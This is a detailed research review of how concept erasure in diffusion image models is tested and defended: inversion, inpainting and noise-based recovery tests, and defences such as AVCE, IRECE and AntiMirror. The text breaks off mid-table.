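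The DDPM inversion test also fails to distinguish between methods that perform very differently on other tests. In the completion test, a model treated with a task vector, the technique behind Moderator, rarely finished the erased object, while a model treated with UCE often did. Under DDPM inversion, the Moderator and UCE models both reproduce the supplied picture. Das and colleagues may be right that UCE leaves the concept in the weights, since the completion test suggests the same. But their conclusion about Moderator rests on a test that any model might fail.

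Other papers have the same problem. Weng and colleagues had an erased model invert a picture into noise and then redraw it, both under an empty prompt, and found everyday objects in over 90 per cent of outputs. In this setup, the two passes largely cancel each other out. *VisualErase* (2026) includes a text-free inversion test, which it calls a probe of "prompt-independent visual knowledge", in its evaluation of erasing Van Gogh's style, a public figure's identity and nudity. How much such a test reveals about a model's knowledge depends on how much of the picture the computed noise retains, which only a control can measure.

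### What the metrics can detect

Das and colleagues follow earlier work in treating a CLIP score of 0.25 or more as a sign that a picture contains the named concept. By that rule, the original model's reconstructions do not contain nudity (0.24), Taylor Swift (0.23), Donald Trump (0.24) or Joe Biden (0.24), although the celebrity classifier recognised all three celebrities at rates of 0.84 or more.

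The CLIP score can also err in the other direction. After AntiMirror, the paper's face-editing tool, altered Joe Biden's face, the classifier's rate fell to 0.05 but the CLIP score rose to 0.27. CLIP compares the whole picture with the text, and Das and colleagues suggest that features such as the person's usual clothes affect the score, which is why they introduced the classifier. In the main experiment, they also compare each erased model's CLIP score with the original model's, which avoids relying on the threshold.

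The classifier's recognition rate reflects how accurately a model reproduces the supplied picture. For every person, models with clearly larger pixel errors have lower recognition rates, whether or not they were edited. The order reverses only between models whose errors are within about 3 per cent of each other. An erased model's rate of 0.86 is therefore not evidence of partial erasure, because the unedited model scores 0.84 for two other people at similar levels of error.

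The paper has no comparable detector for nudity. Most erasure studies use NudeNet, a small classifier that detects exposed body parts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) warns of NudeNet's biases and false positives, and adds a multimodal language model as a second judge. A detector would add little in this experiment, because at an LPIPS of 0.01 the output contains whatever the supplied picture contained.

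Pixel error is also hard to compare between concepts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* found that erased models rebuilt smooth pictures, such as nudes and parachutes in the sky, more accurately than finely textured ones, such as brick churches and Van Gogh's brushwork. The errors of 12.2 for nudity and 33 for Grumpy Cat may differ because skin is smoother than fur, so the lower error for nudity doesn't show that it is harder to erase.

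### Adding noise and asking for someone else

Later in the paper, Das and colleagues use SDEdit to remove a celebrity from a picture. They add random noise to the reconstructed portrait and denoise it with a prompt for an unspecified man or woman. They don't state the denoising strength.

The CLIP score for the celebrity's name was between 0.23 and 0.26 without the edit and between 0.11 and 0.17 with it. The classifier's recognition rate was 0.02 for Joe Biden and 0.00 for the other five people. But the edit changed much more than the face. LPIPS rose to between 0.37 and 0.61, and in the printed examples SDEdit alters Joe Biden's background, hair and tie and gives Brad Pitt a hat. It also turns the two women into cartoon-like sketches, and a celebrity classifier might fail to recognise anyone drawn that way.

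Das and colleagues present SDEdit as a way to replace a concept without modifying the generator's weights, so the model it used had presumably learned these faces and retained them. Yet that model almost never reproduced them, while the erased models, which were meant to have lost them, did so in at least 86 per cent of cases. Recognition in these experiments depended on how much of the portrait the model received and on the content of the prompt, so it is very weak evidence of which model had learned a face.

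The comparison can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the prompt, because the group changed both at once. Separating them would require running the original and erased models on the same noised portraits with an empty prompt, at a strength where the original restores the right person more often than a model that never learned the face. No published study seems to have done this with real photographs of faces, or with nudity.

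### A failure of the service

Das and colleagues have a good reply to these objections, because they are concerned with editing services. A provider that promises its system won't output a particular person's likeness breaks that promise if the system outputs it anyway, wherever the likeness came from. The experiment shows that these erasure methods alone don't stop an editing pipeline from passing on what a user supplies.

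A better erasure method might help if the weights have kept the concept. But if the pipeline copies the concept from the uploaded image, even perfect erasure would not prevent this, and the provider needs to check the input or output images. A provider that took this study as proof of bad erasure might edit the weights more strongly and get the same score again.

The experiment is also a mild version of the service failure, because a system that returns an upload unchanged gives the user nothing new. An edit that made the content more explicit, more convincing or easier to spread would do more harm, but the study didn't test any edits.

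In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it debatable how a commercial editor should respond to an unsafe image with a neutral instruction, such as changing the brightness. The unsafe content already exists, so the edit may create no new harm, but refusing prevents the service from improving and redistributing that content. They score refusal as the better outcome.

One benchmark pairs 660 pictures with nine instructions each. Half of the pictures are safe and half unsafe, with equal numbers from people and AI in each group. The image editors tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT Image 1 Mini and an Alibaba service. Given an unsafe picture and a neutral instruction, these three made the edit in 75.8, 77.6 and 88.0 per cent of cases respectively. A downloadable model run outside any provider's service never refused, which suggests that the refusals come from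 filters that providers add.

The services accepted requests involving sexual pictures least often. Over all nine instructions, the three services accepted 24.4, 14.8 and 38.1 per cent of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures. Gemini and GPT accepted 65.2 and 60.4 per cent of requests involving safe pictures in the same category. Yang, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to mature classifiers for sexual content. They record only whether a system accepted a request, so an accepted edit may still have produced a harmless picture. For Gemini and GPT, acceptance rates for human-made and AI-generated pictures differed by less than two percentage points. This gives some support for using generated pictures to test filters, but not for using them to test erased models.

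Newer editing models make copying even easier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, studied FLUX.1-Kontext, which keeps the reference picture as a separate input alongside the noisy output throughout generation. They measured how much the output drew on each input. In text-to-image generation, the prompt dominated only about the first three steps. In editing, the reference picture dominated most of the process, and the written instruction had less influence. Removing the concept of nudity from the text pathway did not stop the model from producing nudity when the reference picture contained it. Their safeguard, which acts on the output picture and covers both tasks, erased unwanted concepts in 91 per cent of cases for text-to-image generation and 77 per cent for editing.

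## What does an erased model paint into a masked region?

A model that receives a whole portrait can copy the face. Inpainting masks part of the picture, so if the hidden pixels are absent from the input, whatever the model paints there comes from the surroundings, the prompt or what it learned in training. Lu and colleagues included an inpainting test in their comparison of seven erasure methods. This appears to be the only published inpainting test with figures for erased models.

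The group used the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to generate 512 by 512 pixel pictures of each concept. They masked a 225 by 225 pixel square at the centre of each picture and had the erased models fill it. They argue that a model with no knowledge of the concept should be unable to fill the square correctly. They test this with a CLIP score, which compares only the filled square with a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck", and a classifier, which examines the whole picture.

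The table also gives the CLIP scores for whole pictures generated from a typed prompt, with no picture supplied.

| Model | CLIP, filled square | CLIP, typed prompt only | Classifier, whole inpainted picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.5 | 30.2 | 77.7 |
| UCE | 26.9 | 22.4 | 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 21.1 | 69.1 |
| RECE | 26.3 | 21.2 | 68.2 |
| Task vector | 25.9 | 23.1 | 66.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 24.3 | 61.7 |
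| ESD-u | 23.9 | 20.9 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 22.7 | 19.6 | 63.8 |

The classifier detects the erased object in more than 60% of the pictures with every erasure method, but the CLIP scores suggest that some of the models painted very little of it.

### Which network, which prompt, which noise

The preprint and the project page don't specify three settings, which may be recorded in the group's released code. One is which network filled the square. Lu and colleagues built their pipeline on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their erased models are copies of version 1.4. The same unedited inpainting model can't have filled every square, because the scores would then differ only by chance. The group may have placed the erased 1.4 networks in the pipeline, or repeated each erasure on a network trained for inpainting. In the second case, the inpainting and completion results describe different models. It would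 be worse if a dedicated inpainting network produced the original model's row in the table and ordinary networks produced the others, because part of the drop from 29.5 would then reflect inpainting skill rather than erasure.

The prompt is also uncertain. The Diffusers function the group used takes a mask and a text prompt, according to Hugging Face's *Text-Guided Image Inpainting*. On their project page, Lu and colleagues write that the visual tests recovered concepts "using the original prompt", so the prompt probably named the concept. If so, the word alone could have led the original model to draw a truck in the square, and the erased models would also have been responding to the word in their altered way. Repeating the test with an empty prompt would show how much the surroundings alone contribute.

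The preprint describes the mask as a white box. If the group painted white over the picture itself, the hidden part of the truck was gone at any denoising strength. If only the mask was white, that part was gone only at a strength of 1, the default.

### Why the classifier still finds the object

The masked square covers 50,625 of 262,144 pixels, or 19.3 per cent. The rest of the image still shows the garbage truck generated by the original model, often including wheels or part of the cab, and a classifier can recognise the truck from those parts whatever the square contains.

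Classifying the whole picture makes sense in a text-to-image test, where the erased model produces every pixel, but it makes less sense in the inpainting test, where the model produced only about a fifth of them.

The original model's results give a rough ceiling. The classifier recognises 78.0 per cent of the complete pictures that the model generates from a prompt. The source pictures came from the same model, so about 78 per cent of them would have passed before masking, unless the group filtered them. After the original model refilled the masked central square, 77.7 per cent passed, so refilling barely lowered the pass rate.

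The published results don't include a floor, which a tester could measure by leaving the square blank and running the classifier again. The next table applies the retained-share formula to the published percentages, using three assumed values for the floor.

| Method | Share if blank pictures score 40% | Share if they score 50% | Share if they score 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
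| ESD-u | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Task vector | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| STEREO | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

If the classifier recognised half of the blanked pictures, UCE would have kept (69.1 − 50)/(77.7 − 50) = 0.69 of the original model's advantage. For gradient ascent, the share ranges from more than half to a tenth, depending on the classifier's recognition rate for blanked pictures, which nobody has published. The figures above could therefore reflect either a serious failure of erasure or a nearly complete success.

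A blank square is only one possible control. Ordinary photographs don't contain blank squares, so one might cause classification errors for reasons unrelated to trucks. A tester could instead paste in a patch of lawn from another picture, or have the original model fill the square with something else, such as a dog. If there is a dog in the middle of the truck, the classifier may label the image "dog", so an unrelated filling can score lower than a blank square. An erased model that paints substitute objects could also score lower than a blank square.

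Even these controls probably set the baseline too low. A model that never learned about garbage trucks could still extend a green metal panel across the gap, and the repaired panel might help the classifier recognize the truck.

The number of labels also matters, because a classifier with only ten to choose from might pick "garbage truck" on the basis of a wheel at the edge. The preprint's main text refers to an ImageNet classifier, but its appendix refers to one pretrained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset. The classifier probably had more than ten labels, because the airliner, one of the ten erased objects, isn't in Imagenette. STEREO's rate of 0.0 per cent with typed prompts also suggests this, since a classifier choosing among ten labels would sometimes be right by luck.

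### What the square itself shows

Lu and colleagues score only the square to avoid counting the visible truck. But the CLIP score again has no baseline for images without the concept. The typed-prompt results suggest a rough one. The erased models' pictures scored between 19.6 and 24.3, although the classifier found the concept in at most 4.4 per cent of them. The squares from STEREO and ESD-u fall within that range, and those from gradient ascent are just above it. The squares from the other four methods score 1.6 to 2.6 points above 24.3.

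Those CLIP points don't translate into a rate of recovery. In the completion test, ESD-x had a CLIP score of 27.2 and a classifier rate of 37.8 per cent. Task-vector models given prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk had nearly the same CLIP score, 27.1, but a classifier rate of only 10.3 per cent.

The difference between the two CLIP columns is more useful, although one column scores a cropped square and the other scores whole pictures. ESD-x gains 5.7 points when it receives the surroundings, RECE gains 5.1 and UCE gains 4.5. All three methods edit only the cross-attention layers, so their larger gains fit the explanation that such edits leave the rest of the picture-processing network intact. STEREO, ESD-u and task vectors gain about 3 points each, and gradient ascent gains 0.5.

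Lu and colleagues write in the preprint that STEREO and gradient ascent "produce little to no meaningful inpainting", yet the squares from gradient ascent score higher than those from ESD-u. Gradient ascent also had the highest CLIP score of the seven methods with a typed prompt, even though the classifier recognised the concept in only 0.6 per cent of its pictures. The surroundings of the masked region added almost nothing to that score. Gradient ascent tends to replace the erased object with a consistent alternative, and CLIP may rate a related object as fairly close to the name.

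These methods also rank differently on the two measures. ESD-u has the second-lowest score inside the square but the third-highest rate for the whole picture, while gradient ascent has the lowest rate for the whole picture. The visible border can't explain this, because every model received the same kind of border. Perhaps ESD-u fills the gap with neutral texture, which leaves the truck recognisable, while gradient ascent paints a competing object. The averages may also cover different pictures, since the classifier results exclude the three painting styles and the CLIP averages appear to include them. Separate scores for each concept would help decide between these explanations.

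Scoring only the cropped square can also mislead. The correct middle of a garbage truck may be a plain panel that CLIP doesn't associate with trucks, and a complete miniature truck painted inside the square would score well without fitting the picture. A tester could check for the first problem by scoring the same square in the unmasked source pictures.

### The Starry Night

In the preprint's main example, Lu and colleagues erased Van Gogh with a task vector, but the model still filled in a recognisable version of *The Starry Night*. They find this notable because task vectors resist searches well. However, the classifier's averages exclude styles, so they don't show how well the model without Van Gogh resisted searches. The project page makes the same claim about erased concepts in general, which the average CLIP score of 25.9 modestly supports.

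Recognising the painting is a weak test, because four-fifths of the picture remained visible and most viewers would recognise it with the centre blank. If the filled square looks right, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorised this painting, which probably appeared many times in its training data. It may be extending the visible brushwork, since short curved strokes in blue and yellow surround the gap. Or it may still be able to apply Van Gogh's style to new subjects, which is the possibility that matters for erasure.

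The completion results weakly support the brushwork explanation. Task-vector models completed only 6.1 per cent of the erased objects at the later handover, where the latent was a blur with no fine strokes to extend, whereas the inpainting border is sharp. This is only a loose comparison, because the completion figure covers objects.

A better test would use the same mask and a neutral prompt on three paintings. One would be *The Starry Night*, and an artist would make the other two after the model's training cutoff, one in Van Gogh's style and one in an invented style with equally bold strokes. Judges would compare each filled square with the same part of the original painting.

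| Supplied painting | If the model only remembers the painting | If it only extends brushwork | If it relies on knowledge of the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Starry Night* | Good fill | Good fill | Good fill |
| New painting in Van Gogh's manner | Poor fill | Good fill | Good fill |
| New painting in an invented manner | Poor fill | Good fill | Poor fill |

Results on *The Starry Night* alone can't distinguish the explanations, because all three predict a good fill. The important comparison is between the two new paintings, the Van Gogh imitation and the one in an invented manner. If the original model does better on the imitation, that advantage comes from knowledge of the style, and the test shows how much of that knowledge the erased model has kept. To test for memory of *The Starry Night* itself, judges could check whether the large spiral in the sky reappears in its actual position.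 A model that only extended the brushwork might paint swirls, but it would be unlikely to put the spiral in the right place.

Concept erasure can also be tested without a surrounding image. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) lightly fine-tune models after erasure with UCE or ESD and test whether the concept comes back. They conclude that current methods fall short of genuine, irreversible removal. Because fine-tuning can teach the concept as well as reveal it, this test also needs a control that measures how quickly a model that never learned the concept acquires it from the same training.

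### The size and position of the hole

A small mask makes the task too easy. If it covers a few bricks in a church wall, any competent denoiser can continue the pattern. A very large mask leaves too little context. Doubling the side of Lu and colleagues' square to 450 pixels would hide 77 per cent of the picture and leave a frame only 31 pixels wide. Even the original model might not paint a church from that unless the prompt named one.

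When the whole picture is masked, the test becomes ordinary text-to-image generation. Dedicated inpainting networks can also generate images this way. According to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion inpainting* model card, the developers masked the whole image in 25 per cent of cases during inpainting training. A good fill under a very large mask may therefore depend almost entirely on the prompt.

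The difficulty of filling a masked region depends on its shape as well as its area. The centre of the 225-pixel square is about 112 pixels from the nearest visible pixel. A strip of the same area across the full width of the picture would be 99 pixels high, and no hidden pixel would be more than about 50 pixels from a visible one. The strip should be easier to fill by continuing what lies above and below it.

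The mask's position matters most for objects, because some parts identify an object much better than others. A square at the centre of a church photograph may hide only wall and leave the steeple visible, so the model can succeed by extending the stone. The same square may cover a golf ball completely, and with only grass visible, the model may have no reason to paint a ball unless the prompt asks for one. Lu and colleagues used the same central square throughout, so their average combines tests of very different difficulty.

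The best test of whether a model retains a concept uses a mask that hides the concept's defining part and leaves little direct evidence of it nearby. The surroundings should still make a model that has learned the concept likely to paint it. Suppose a photograph shows a golfer lining up a putt, and the mask covers the ball and some of the grass around it. The original model might paint a dimpled white ball even with an empty prompt. A model that had learned golf courses but never golf balls would probably paint more grass, or perhaps a smooth white ball from another sport. If the erased model painted dimples, they would be evidence of recovery, because the visible part of the picture doesn't show any.

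Testers could select such pictures before running the erased model. They would mask the defining part of each picture, keep the pictures that a classifier no longer recognises, and then narrow these to the ones that the original model reliably restores under a neutral prompt. This lowers the copying baseline but keeps the original model clearly above it, so the test can show whether the erased model has lost that advantage. Repeating the test with several mask sizes would show at what size the surroundings are no longer enough.

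### Nudity and faces

No published evaluation appears to report what a model paints into a masked region after a developer has erased nudity or a real person's face. Lu and colleagues' thirteen concepts are all objects and painting styles. Tests that include nudity have used other inputs. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, for example, inverts complete pictures. The benchmark by Weng and colleagues covers text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents, but not inpainting.

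Recent method papers still rely on typed prompts for at least some of their main results. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that can erase 100 celebrities at once. For objects, the paper measures erasure on 200 images per class, all generated from the same kind of short prompt.

Some research on harmful inpainting protects the photograph instead of editing the generator. One defence is to add imperceptible noise to a photograph so that editing models fail on it. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing versions don't work well against edits made with a mask, and proposes a more robust one. Such work tests whether a model can alter a protected photograph, so it doesn't show what an erased model would do with an unprotected one.

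The object results are a poor guide to what such a test would find. A mask over a face removes most of the evidence of who the person is, although hair, clothes and setting may still give hints. The copying baseline for identity should therefore be low, and if a model repeatedly restored the right person under a neutral prompt, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had kept the likeness. Nudity results would be harder to interpret, because a model could fill the region using general knowledge of skin and anatomy together with whatever remains visible. A detector would have to examine only the filled region, or it would have the same flaw as the whole-picture classifier.

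## Can erasure be made to hold when a picture is supplied?

A developer can try to make erasure hold against supplied pictures by editing more of the model's weights, disturbing the picture during denoising, or checking what users upload and what the service returns. Researchers have published defences of all three kinds, but none of their tests includes a copying baseline, so it is often unclear whether a defence removed the model's knowledge of the concept or only stopped the model from copying the picture.

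### Editing the layers that handle the picture

Many edits leave a model's self-attention layers unchanged, and these layers help the model complete a half-visible object regardless of the prompt. Deng and colleagues' method, Auditing-Aware Unlearning (AVCE), edits both self-attention and cross-attention. It works in three stages, illustrated here with the concept "golf ball".

1. The program searches for text embeddings that have the same effect on the model as "golf ball" but lie far from the embedding of that name. It runs ten searches and combines the successful ones into a single embedding, the anchor.
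2. It edits the cross-attention matrices in one algebraic step, so that the anchor produces roughly what an empty prompt would. It also shrinks the self-attention layers' response to features of golf balls.
3. It fine-tunes the two sets of layers in turn, for 500 rounds in all.

Each search looks for an embedding c that minimises the average of

‖ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, c₀)‖² − 0.5 · ‖c − c₀‖ + 0.3 · ‖ε̃(z_t, c) − ε̃(z_t, c₀)‖²

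where c₀ is the embedding of the name. The first term keeps the candidate's effect close to the name's, and the second pushes the candidate away from the name. In the third, ε̃ is the network's estimate with its attention maps fixed at those for the name, which penalises candidates that work only by redirecting attention. The anchor lies in the main direction of the successful candidates, as far from the name as the most distant of them.

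The search concerns only text. The self-attention edit should matter more for pictures, because those layers don't read the prompt. To find the features to shrink, the program runs the model on a noisy latent with the prompt "golf ball" and again with an empty prompt. It then averages the features that enter each self-attention layer, giving most weight to the positions where the words made the most difference. If v is the resulting average for a single concept, the new key and value matrices are

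W_new = W · (I + v·vᵀ)⁻¹

The edit shrinks features in the direction of v by a factor of 1 + |v|² and leaves features at right angles to v unchanged. If |v|² is 4, the layer's response in that direction falls to a fifth of its original value. For several concepts, the formula averages their v·vᵀ terms, which weakens the edit for each one. With ten concepts whose vectors are at right angles to one another and each have |v|² = 4, the response to each falls only to 0.71 of its original value.

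Fine-tuning then adjusts the cross-attention layers mainly to reduce

‖ε_new(z_t, c₀) − ε_old(z_t, ∅)‖²

and the self-attention layers mainly to reduce

‖ε_mix(z_t, c₀) − ε_mix(z_t, ∅)‖²

Here ∅ is the empty prompt, and ε_mix is the edited model's estimate with its original cross-attention layers restored. The first expression makes the name act like an empty prompt. The second trains the self-attention layers to ignore the name even when cross-attention still passes it on. Another term does the same for the anchor, and a heavily weighted term keeps the estimates for neutral prompts close to the original model's.

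The group tests the model with a picture of a golf ball and an empty prompt, but none of these terms trains it on that combination. The training target for the name is the original model's empty-prompt estimate, which would complete the ball if given a half-visible one. Any resistance to pictures must therefore come from the self-attention edits or from side effects of the training.

The group tested erasure with a promptless version of Sharma and colleagues' partial diffusion, using a noise ratio of 0.6 and 50 pictures of each concept generated by the original model. The table gives the results for SDXL.

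| Erased from SDXL | CRS, AVCE | CRS, other methods | CCS, AVCE | CCS, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | 0.82 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.18 | 0.62–0.85 |
| Nudity | 0.79 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.21 | 0.65–0.87 |
| Five painting styles | 0.85 | 0.14–0.24 | 0.15 | 0.60–0.83 |

Deng and colleagues count a high CRS and a low CCS as success, and by that standard AVCE is far ahead. But their CRS is hard to interpret, because they define it as the CLIP similarity between the output and the original model's picture of the concept, so a high score would mean that the concept came back. Sharma and colleagues' formula can't explain the figures either, because it never gives more than 0.5. If Deng and colleagues reported 1 minus the similarity, the similarity would be about 0.18, which is lower than CLIP usually gives two unrelated photographs. AVCE's two scores also add to exactly 1.00 in all three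 rows, as they would if one had been calculated from the other, though this may be a coincidence. A count of how many outputs contained a golf ball would be much clearer.

The comparison for objects is also weaker than it looks. The group erased ten objects at once, which broke the model when they used UCE or RECE. With the other six methods, the model still produced the objects in 64 to 78 per cent of pictures when the prompt named them, compared with 87 per cent for the unedited model and 8 per cent with AVCE. Since these six methods failed on typed prompts, it is unsurprising that they also failed when a picture was supplied.

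In published tests, AVCE made the model moderately worse at generating everyday scenes. On 30,000 captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.62 to 30.58. FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ as a group from real ones, rose from 11.92 to 14.87, compared with 13.87 for ESD. These averages are a poor measure of damage to the concepts most at risk. Erasing golf balls could ruin pictures of tennis balls and hardly change either score. Both scores also come from typed prompts, so they don't measure whether the edited model can still complete a noised photograph of something other than the erased concept.

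### Better erasure or only a better score?

A model hardened against one test may still fail another. RECE erases adversarial embeddings and holds up well against prompts found by search, but it often finished objects in Lu and colleagues' completion test.

AVCE held up against attacks that its training didn't include. Three programs that search for adversarial prompts brought back the erased objects in 14.5 to 17.2 per cent of cases with AVCE, compared with 68.2 to 80.4 per cent with STEREO. However, these attacks resemble AVCE's own search for embeddings, so they are weak evidence about whether its erasure holds when a picture is supplied.

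The picture test is also narrower than its description suggests. Deng and colleagues averaged the scores over six guidance weights between 1 and 10. With an empty prompt, guidance has nothing to amplify, so all six weights should produce the same picture unless the program represents the empty prompt differently from the empty baseline it is compared with. Varying the noise ratio would have tested much more.

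A perfect score may be the wrong goal. Even a model that had never learned golf balls would return one from a lightly noised photograph. If an edited model does so less often, without being worse at denoising in general, some part of it must still recognise golf balls and treat them differently from other textured white balls. Training that pushes the score towards zero can therefore teach the model to detect the concept and spoil it. A provider might be happy with that, but it isn't erasure, and light fine-tuning might reverse it. The target for a picture test should be the copying baseline.

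Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one audit and did not test attacks adapted to the anchor or recovery by fine-tuning. More convincing tests would use several noise levels, masked regions, and real photographs instead of pictures generated by the original model, and would include rival methods that learn from pictures. The paper lists text-image collaborative erasing, a 2025 method, among fine-tuning approaches but does not include it in its eight baselines.

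### Replacing part of the picture with noise

IRECE, a defence by Weng and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and intervenes once during generation. After ten of 50 denoising steps, the program measures how strongly each part of the latent attends to the name of the erased concept, such as "truck". It adds up these attention maps across the layers and marks every position above a threshold. It then replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh noise:

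z_t* = (1 − M) · z_t + M · ξ

M is 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is random noise. The erased model runs the remaining steps as usual. In effect, IRECE turns the request into an inpainting task with a hole where the truck was.

The group tested it on its own benchmark, M-ErasureBench, with ten everyday classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 150 pictures of each class, and DDIM inversion turned them into noise. The group measured how often an object detector found the erased object in the regenerated picture. Receler, one of the three erasure methods, adds small trained modules to the model and hardens them against adversarial prompts. The percentages below are for an empty prompt, except in the first column.

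| Method | Typed prompt, no picture | Erased model inverts | The same, with IRECE | Original model inverts | The same, with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 94.4 | 42.2 | 79.0 | 37.9 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 94.9 | 54.4 | 95.2 | 54.7 |

The paper's abstract says that IRECE reduces reappearance by "up to 40%" in the hardest setting, where the erased model inverts the picture itself. That figure is in percentage points and is the smallest of the three reductions. UCE's rate fell by 40.5 points (43 per cent of its starting rate), Receler's by 52.2 (55 per cent) and ESD's by 57.8 (62 per cent). Even with IRECE, every method still reproduced the object more often than it did from a typed prompt.

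Without IRECE, UCE's rates are nearly the same whether the original or edited model inverts the picture. This fits the algebra of UCE, which hardly changes the prediction for an empty prompt, so the two models are almost interchangeable here. When the edited model inverted the picture under the erased object's name, UCE's rate was still 91.2 per cent, but under the word "object" it was 47.9 per cent. The edited name seems to act almost like an empty prompt. The lower rate for "object" probably comes from inversion errors under strong guidance rather than erasure.

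IRECE destroys most of what the model could copy, so the cases where the object still returns are more interesting than those where it doesn't. When the original model inverts the pictures, all three methods use its attention maps, yet the object returns nearly twice as often with UCE as with ESD. UCE may have kept more of the knowledge needed to fill the hole, as its completion results also suggest. An outline left outside the mask could also prompt the model to redraw the object. Weng and colleagues don't report results for the unedited model with IRECE, so it's unclear how much of the protection comes from the noise rather than the erasure.

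A low threshold marks too large a region and removes neighbouring things, while a high one leaves traces of the object. Adding the noise too early disrupts the whole composition because the layout is still forming, and adding it too late leaves the model too few steps to blend the new content in. The group gives examples to support its claim that the rest of the picture survives, but no measurements.

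All of this assumes that the concept occupies a particular part of the picture, which a painter's style doesn't. If the attention map for "Van Gogh" covers the whole canvas, IRECE replaces everything and returns a picture unrelated to the upload. If no position passes the threshold, the painting is unchanged. If only the swirls in the sky pass, the model has to fill the hole using the surrounding brushwork as context, and may continue that brushwork. The benchmark contains no styles, so nobody knows which outcome is most common.

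IRECE suits a hosted service better than a released model. The version that uses maps from the original model requires the operator to keep that model, with the concept intact, alongside the erased one. Anyone who runs the software themselves can also skip IRECE.

### Checking what goes in and comes out

Das and colleagues designed AntiMirror to work on the finished picture without needing a prompt. Face-detection software cuts out the face, and Espresso, a detector from some of the same researchers, checks whether it belongs to a listed celebrity. If so, the program draws a map of the eyes, nose, lips and chin, then enlarges or shifts some of these regions. A network trained on faces redraws the face to match the new map, and blending software fits it back into the background.

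The next table compares AntiMirror with SDEdit on the six public figures from the reconstruction experiment. Recognition is again the rate from the celebrity classifier, which is separate from Espresso. A lower LPIPS means the output is closer to the supplied picture.

| Person | Recognition, SDEdit | Recognition, AntiMirror | LPIPS, SDEdit | LPIPS, AntiMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
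| Taylor Swift | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Brad Pitt | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Elon Musk | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Donald Trump | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Joe Biden | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

SDEdit hides identity slightly better, but AntiMirror preserves more of the picture. LPIPS averages 0.35 for AntiMirror, 0.52 for SDEdit and 0.04 with no defence. Part of the gap arises because the group gave SDEdit only the prompt "random man" or "random woman". In their own examples, longer prompts that described the clothes and setting kept more of the original. They object that such prompts need tailoring to each picture, which is a fair objection for a service that handles many uploads. A lower denoising strength would also have kept more of the picture, but it would have hidden identity less well.

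People might still recognise the altered faces. AntiMirror leaves hair, clothes and background in place, and CLIP scores for the celebrities' names hardly changed. The study didn't test this with human viewers. Jolie's rate of 0.23 could mean that Espresso missed some of her pictures or that the changes to her features were too small, and the published figures don't separate the two.

An output check examines pixels, so it works however the content got into the picture. It can catch what erasure alone can't stop, such as an upload that the model rebuilds by exact inversion or returns after light noise is added. An input check can refuse an upload before the service alters it, but it misses innocent photographs that become unacceptable because of what the prompt or the model adds. A service that accepts pictures therefore needs both checks.

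Screening works only for known targets, so a detector with a list of celebrities doesn't protect a private person, whose photograph is just as easy to upload. Das and colleagues suggest adding a filter against uploads altered to evade detection and extending screening to nudity and copyrighted characters, but they test neither. They also prefer altering a face to refusing the request, since a service can't easily tell a malicious user from one who triggered the check by accident. But a realistic photograph with one person's face changed could mislead viewers, a harm that LPIPS doesn't measure. The check also protects only the service that runs it, since anyone with a downloaded model can delete it.

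### What related concepts lose

For a released model, the developer has to rely on edits to the weights, and a strong edit to one concept can damage others. A model uses much the same features to denoise a horse and a donkey, so an edit that makes it unable to restore a horse's legs and mane from noise may also make it worse at restoring a donkey's.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, offer both a theorem and an experiment on this problem. The theorem concerns the activations inside the network, meaning the numbers that one cross-attention layer produces partway through generation. All the activations that lead to pictures of horses form a region. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of this region, with a small margin around it, that overlaps the regions of other concepts. The theorem states that

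γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces a horse after erasure, and γ limits how far, on average, the edit moves the activations for other concepts. L limits how much the probability of a concept can change when the activations move by one unit. If κ is above zero, ε and γ can't both be zero, so perfect erasure always moves the activations for some other concept.

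In the proof, an edit that stops a prompt from producing horses must move the prompt's activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, the edit moves some of their activations too.

The second step needs a strong assumption, because κ is a share of the horse's region, while γ averages over prompts for every other concept. In a model with a thousand concepts, if horses overlapped only with donkeys, most prompts could stay where they were. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, which presumably covers this gap.

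More importantly, the theorem only concerns how far an edit moves the model's activations. L guarantees that a small movement has a small effect, but a large movement need not have a large one. An edit could shift the activations for "donkey" a long way and still leave the model drawing good donkeys, so the evidence of harm comes from the experiment.

Wang and colleagues ran thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. A CLIP-based classifier labelled the pictures. The table shows six of the methods, including TRUST, which fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts. Related concepts, such as donkeys when the target is horses, are those whose activations are close to the target's.

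| Method | Target suppressed when named (%) | Related concepts kept (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
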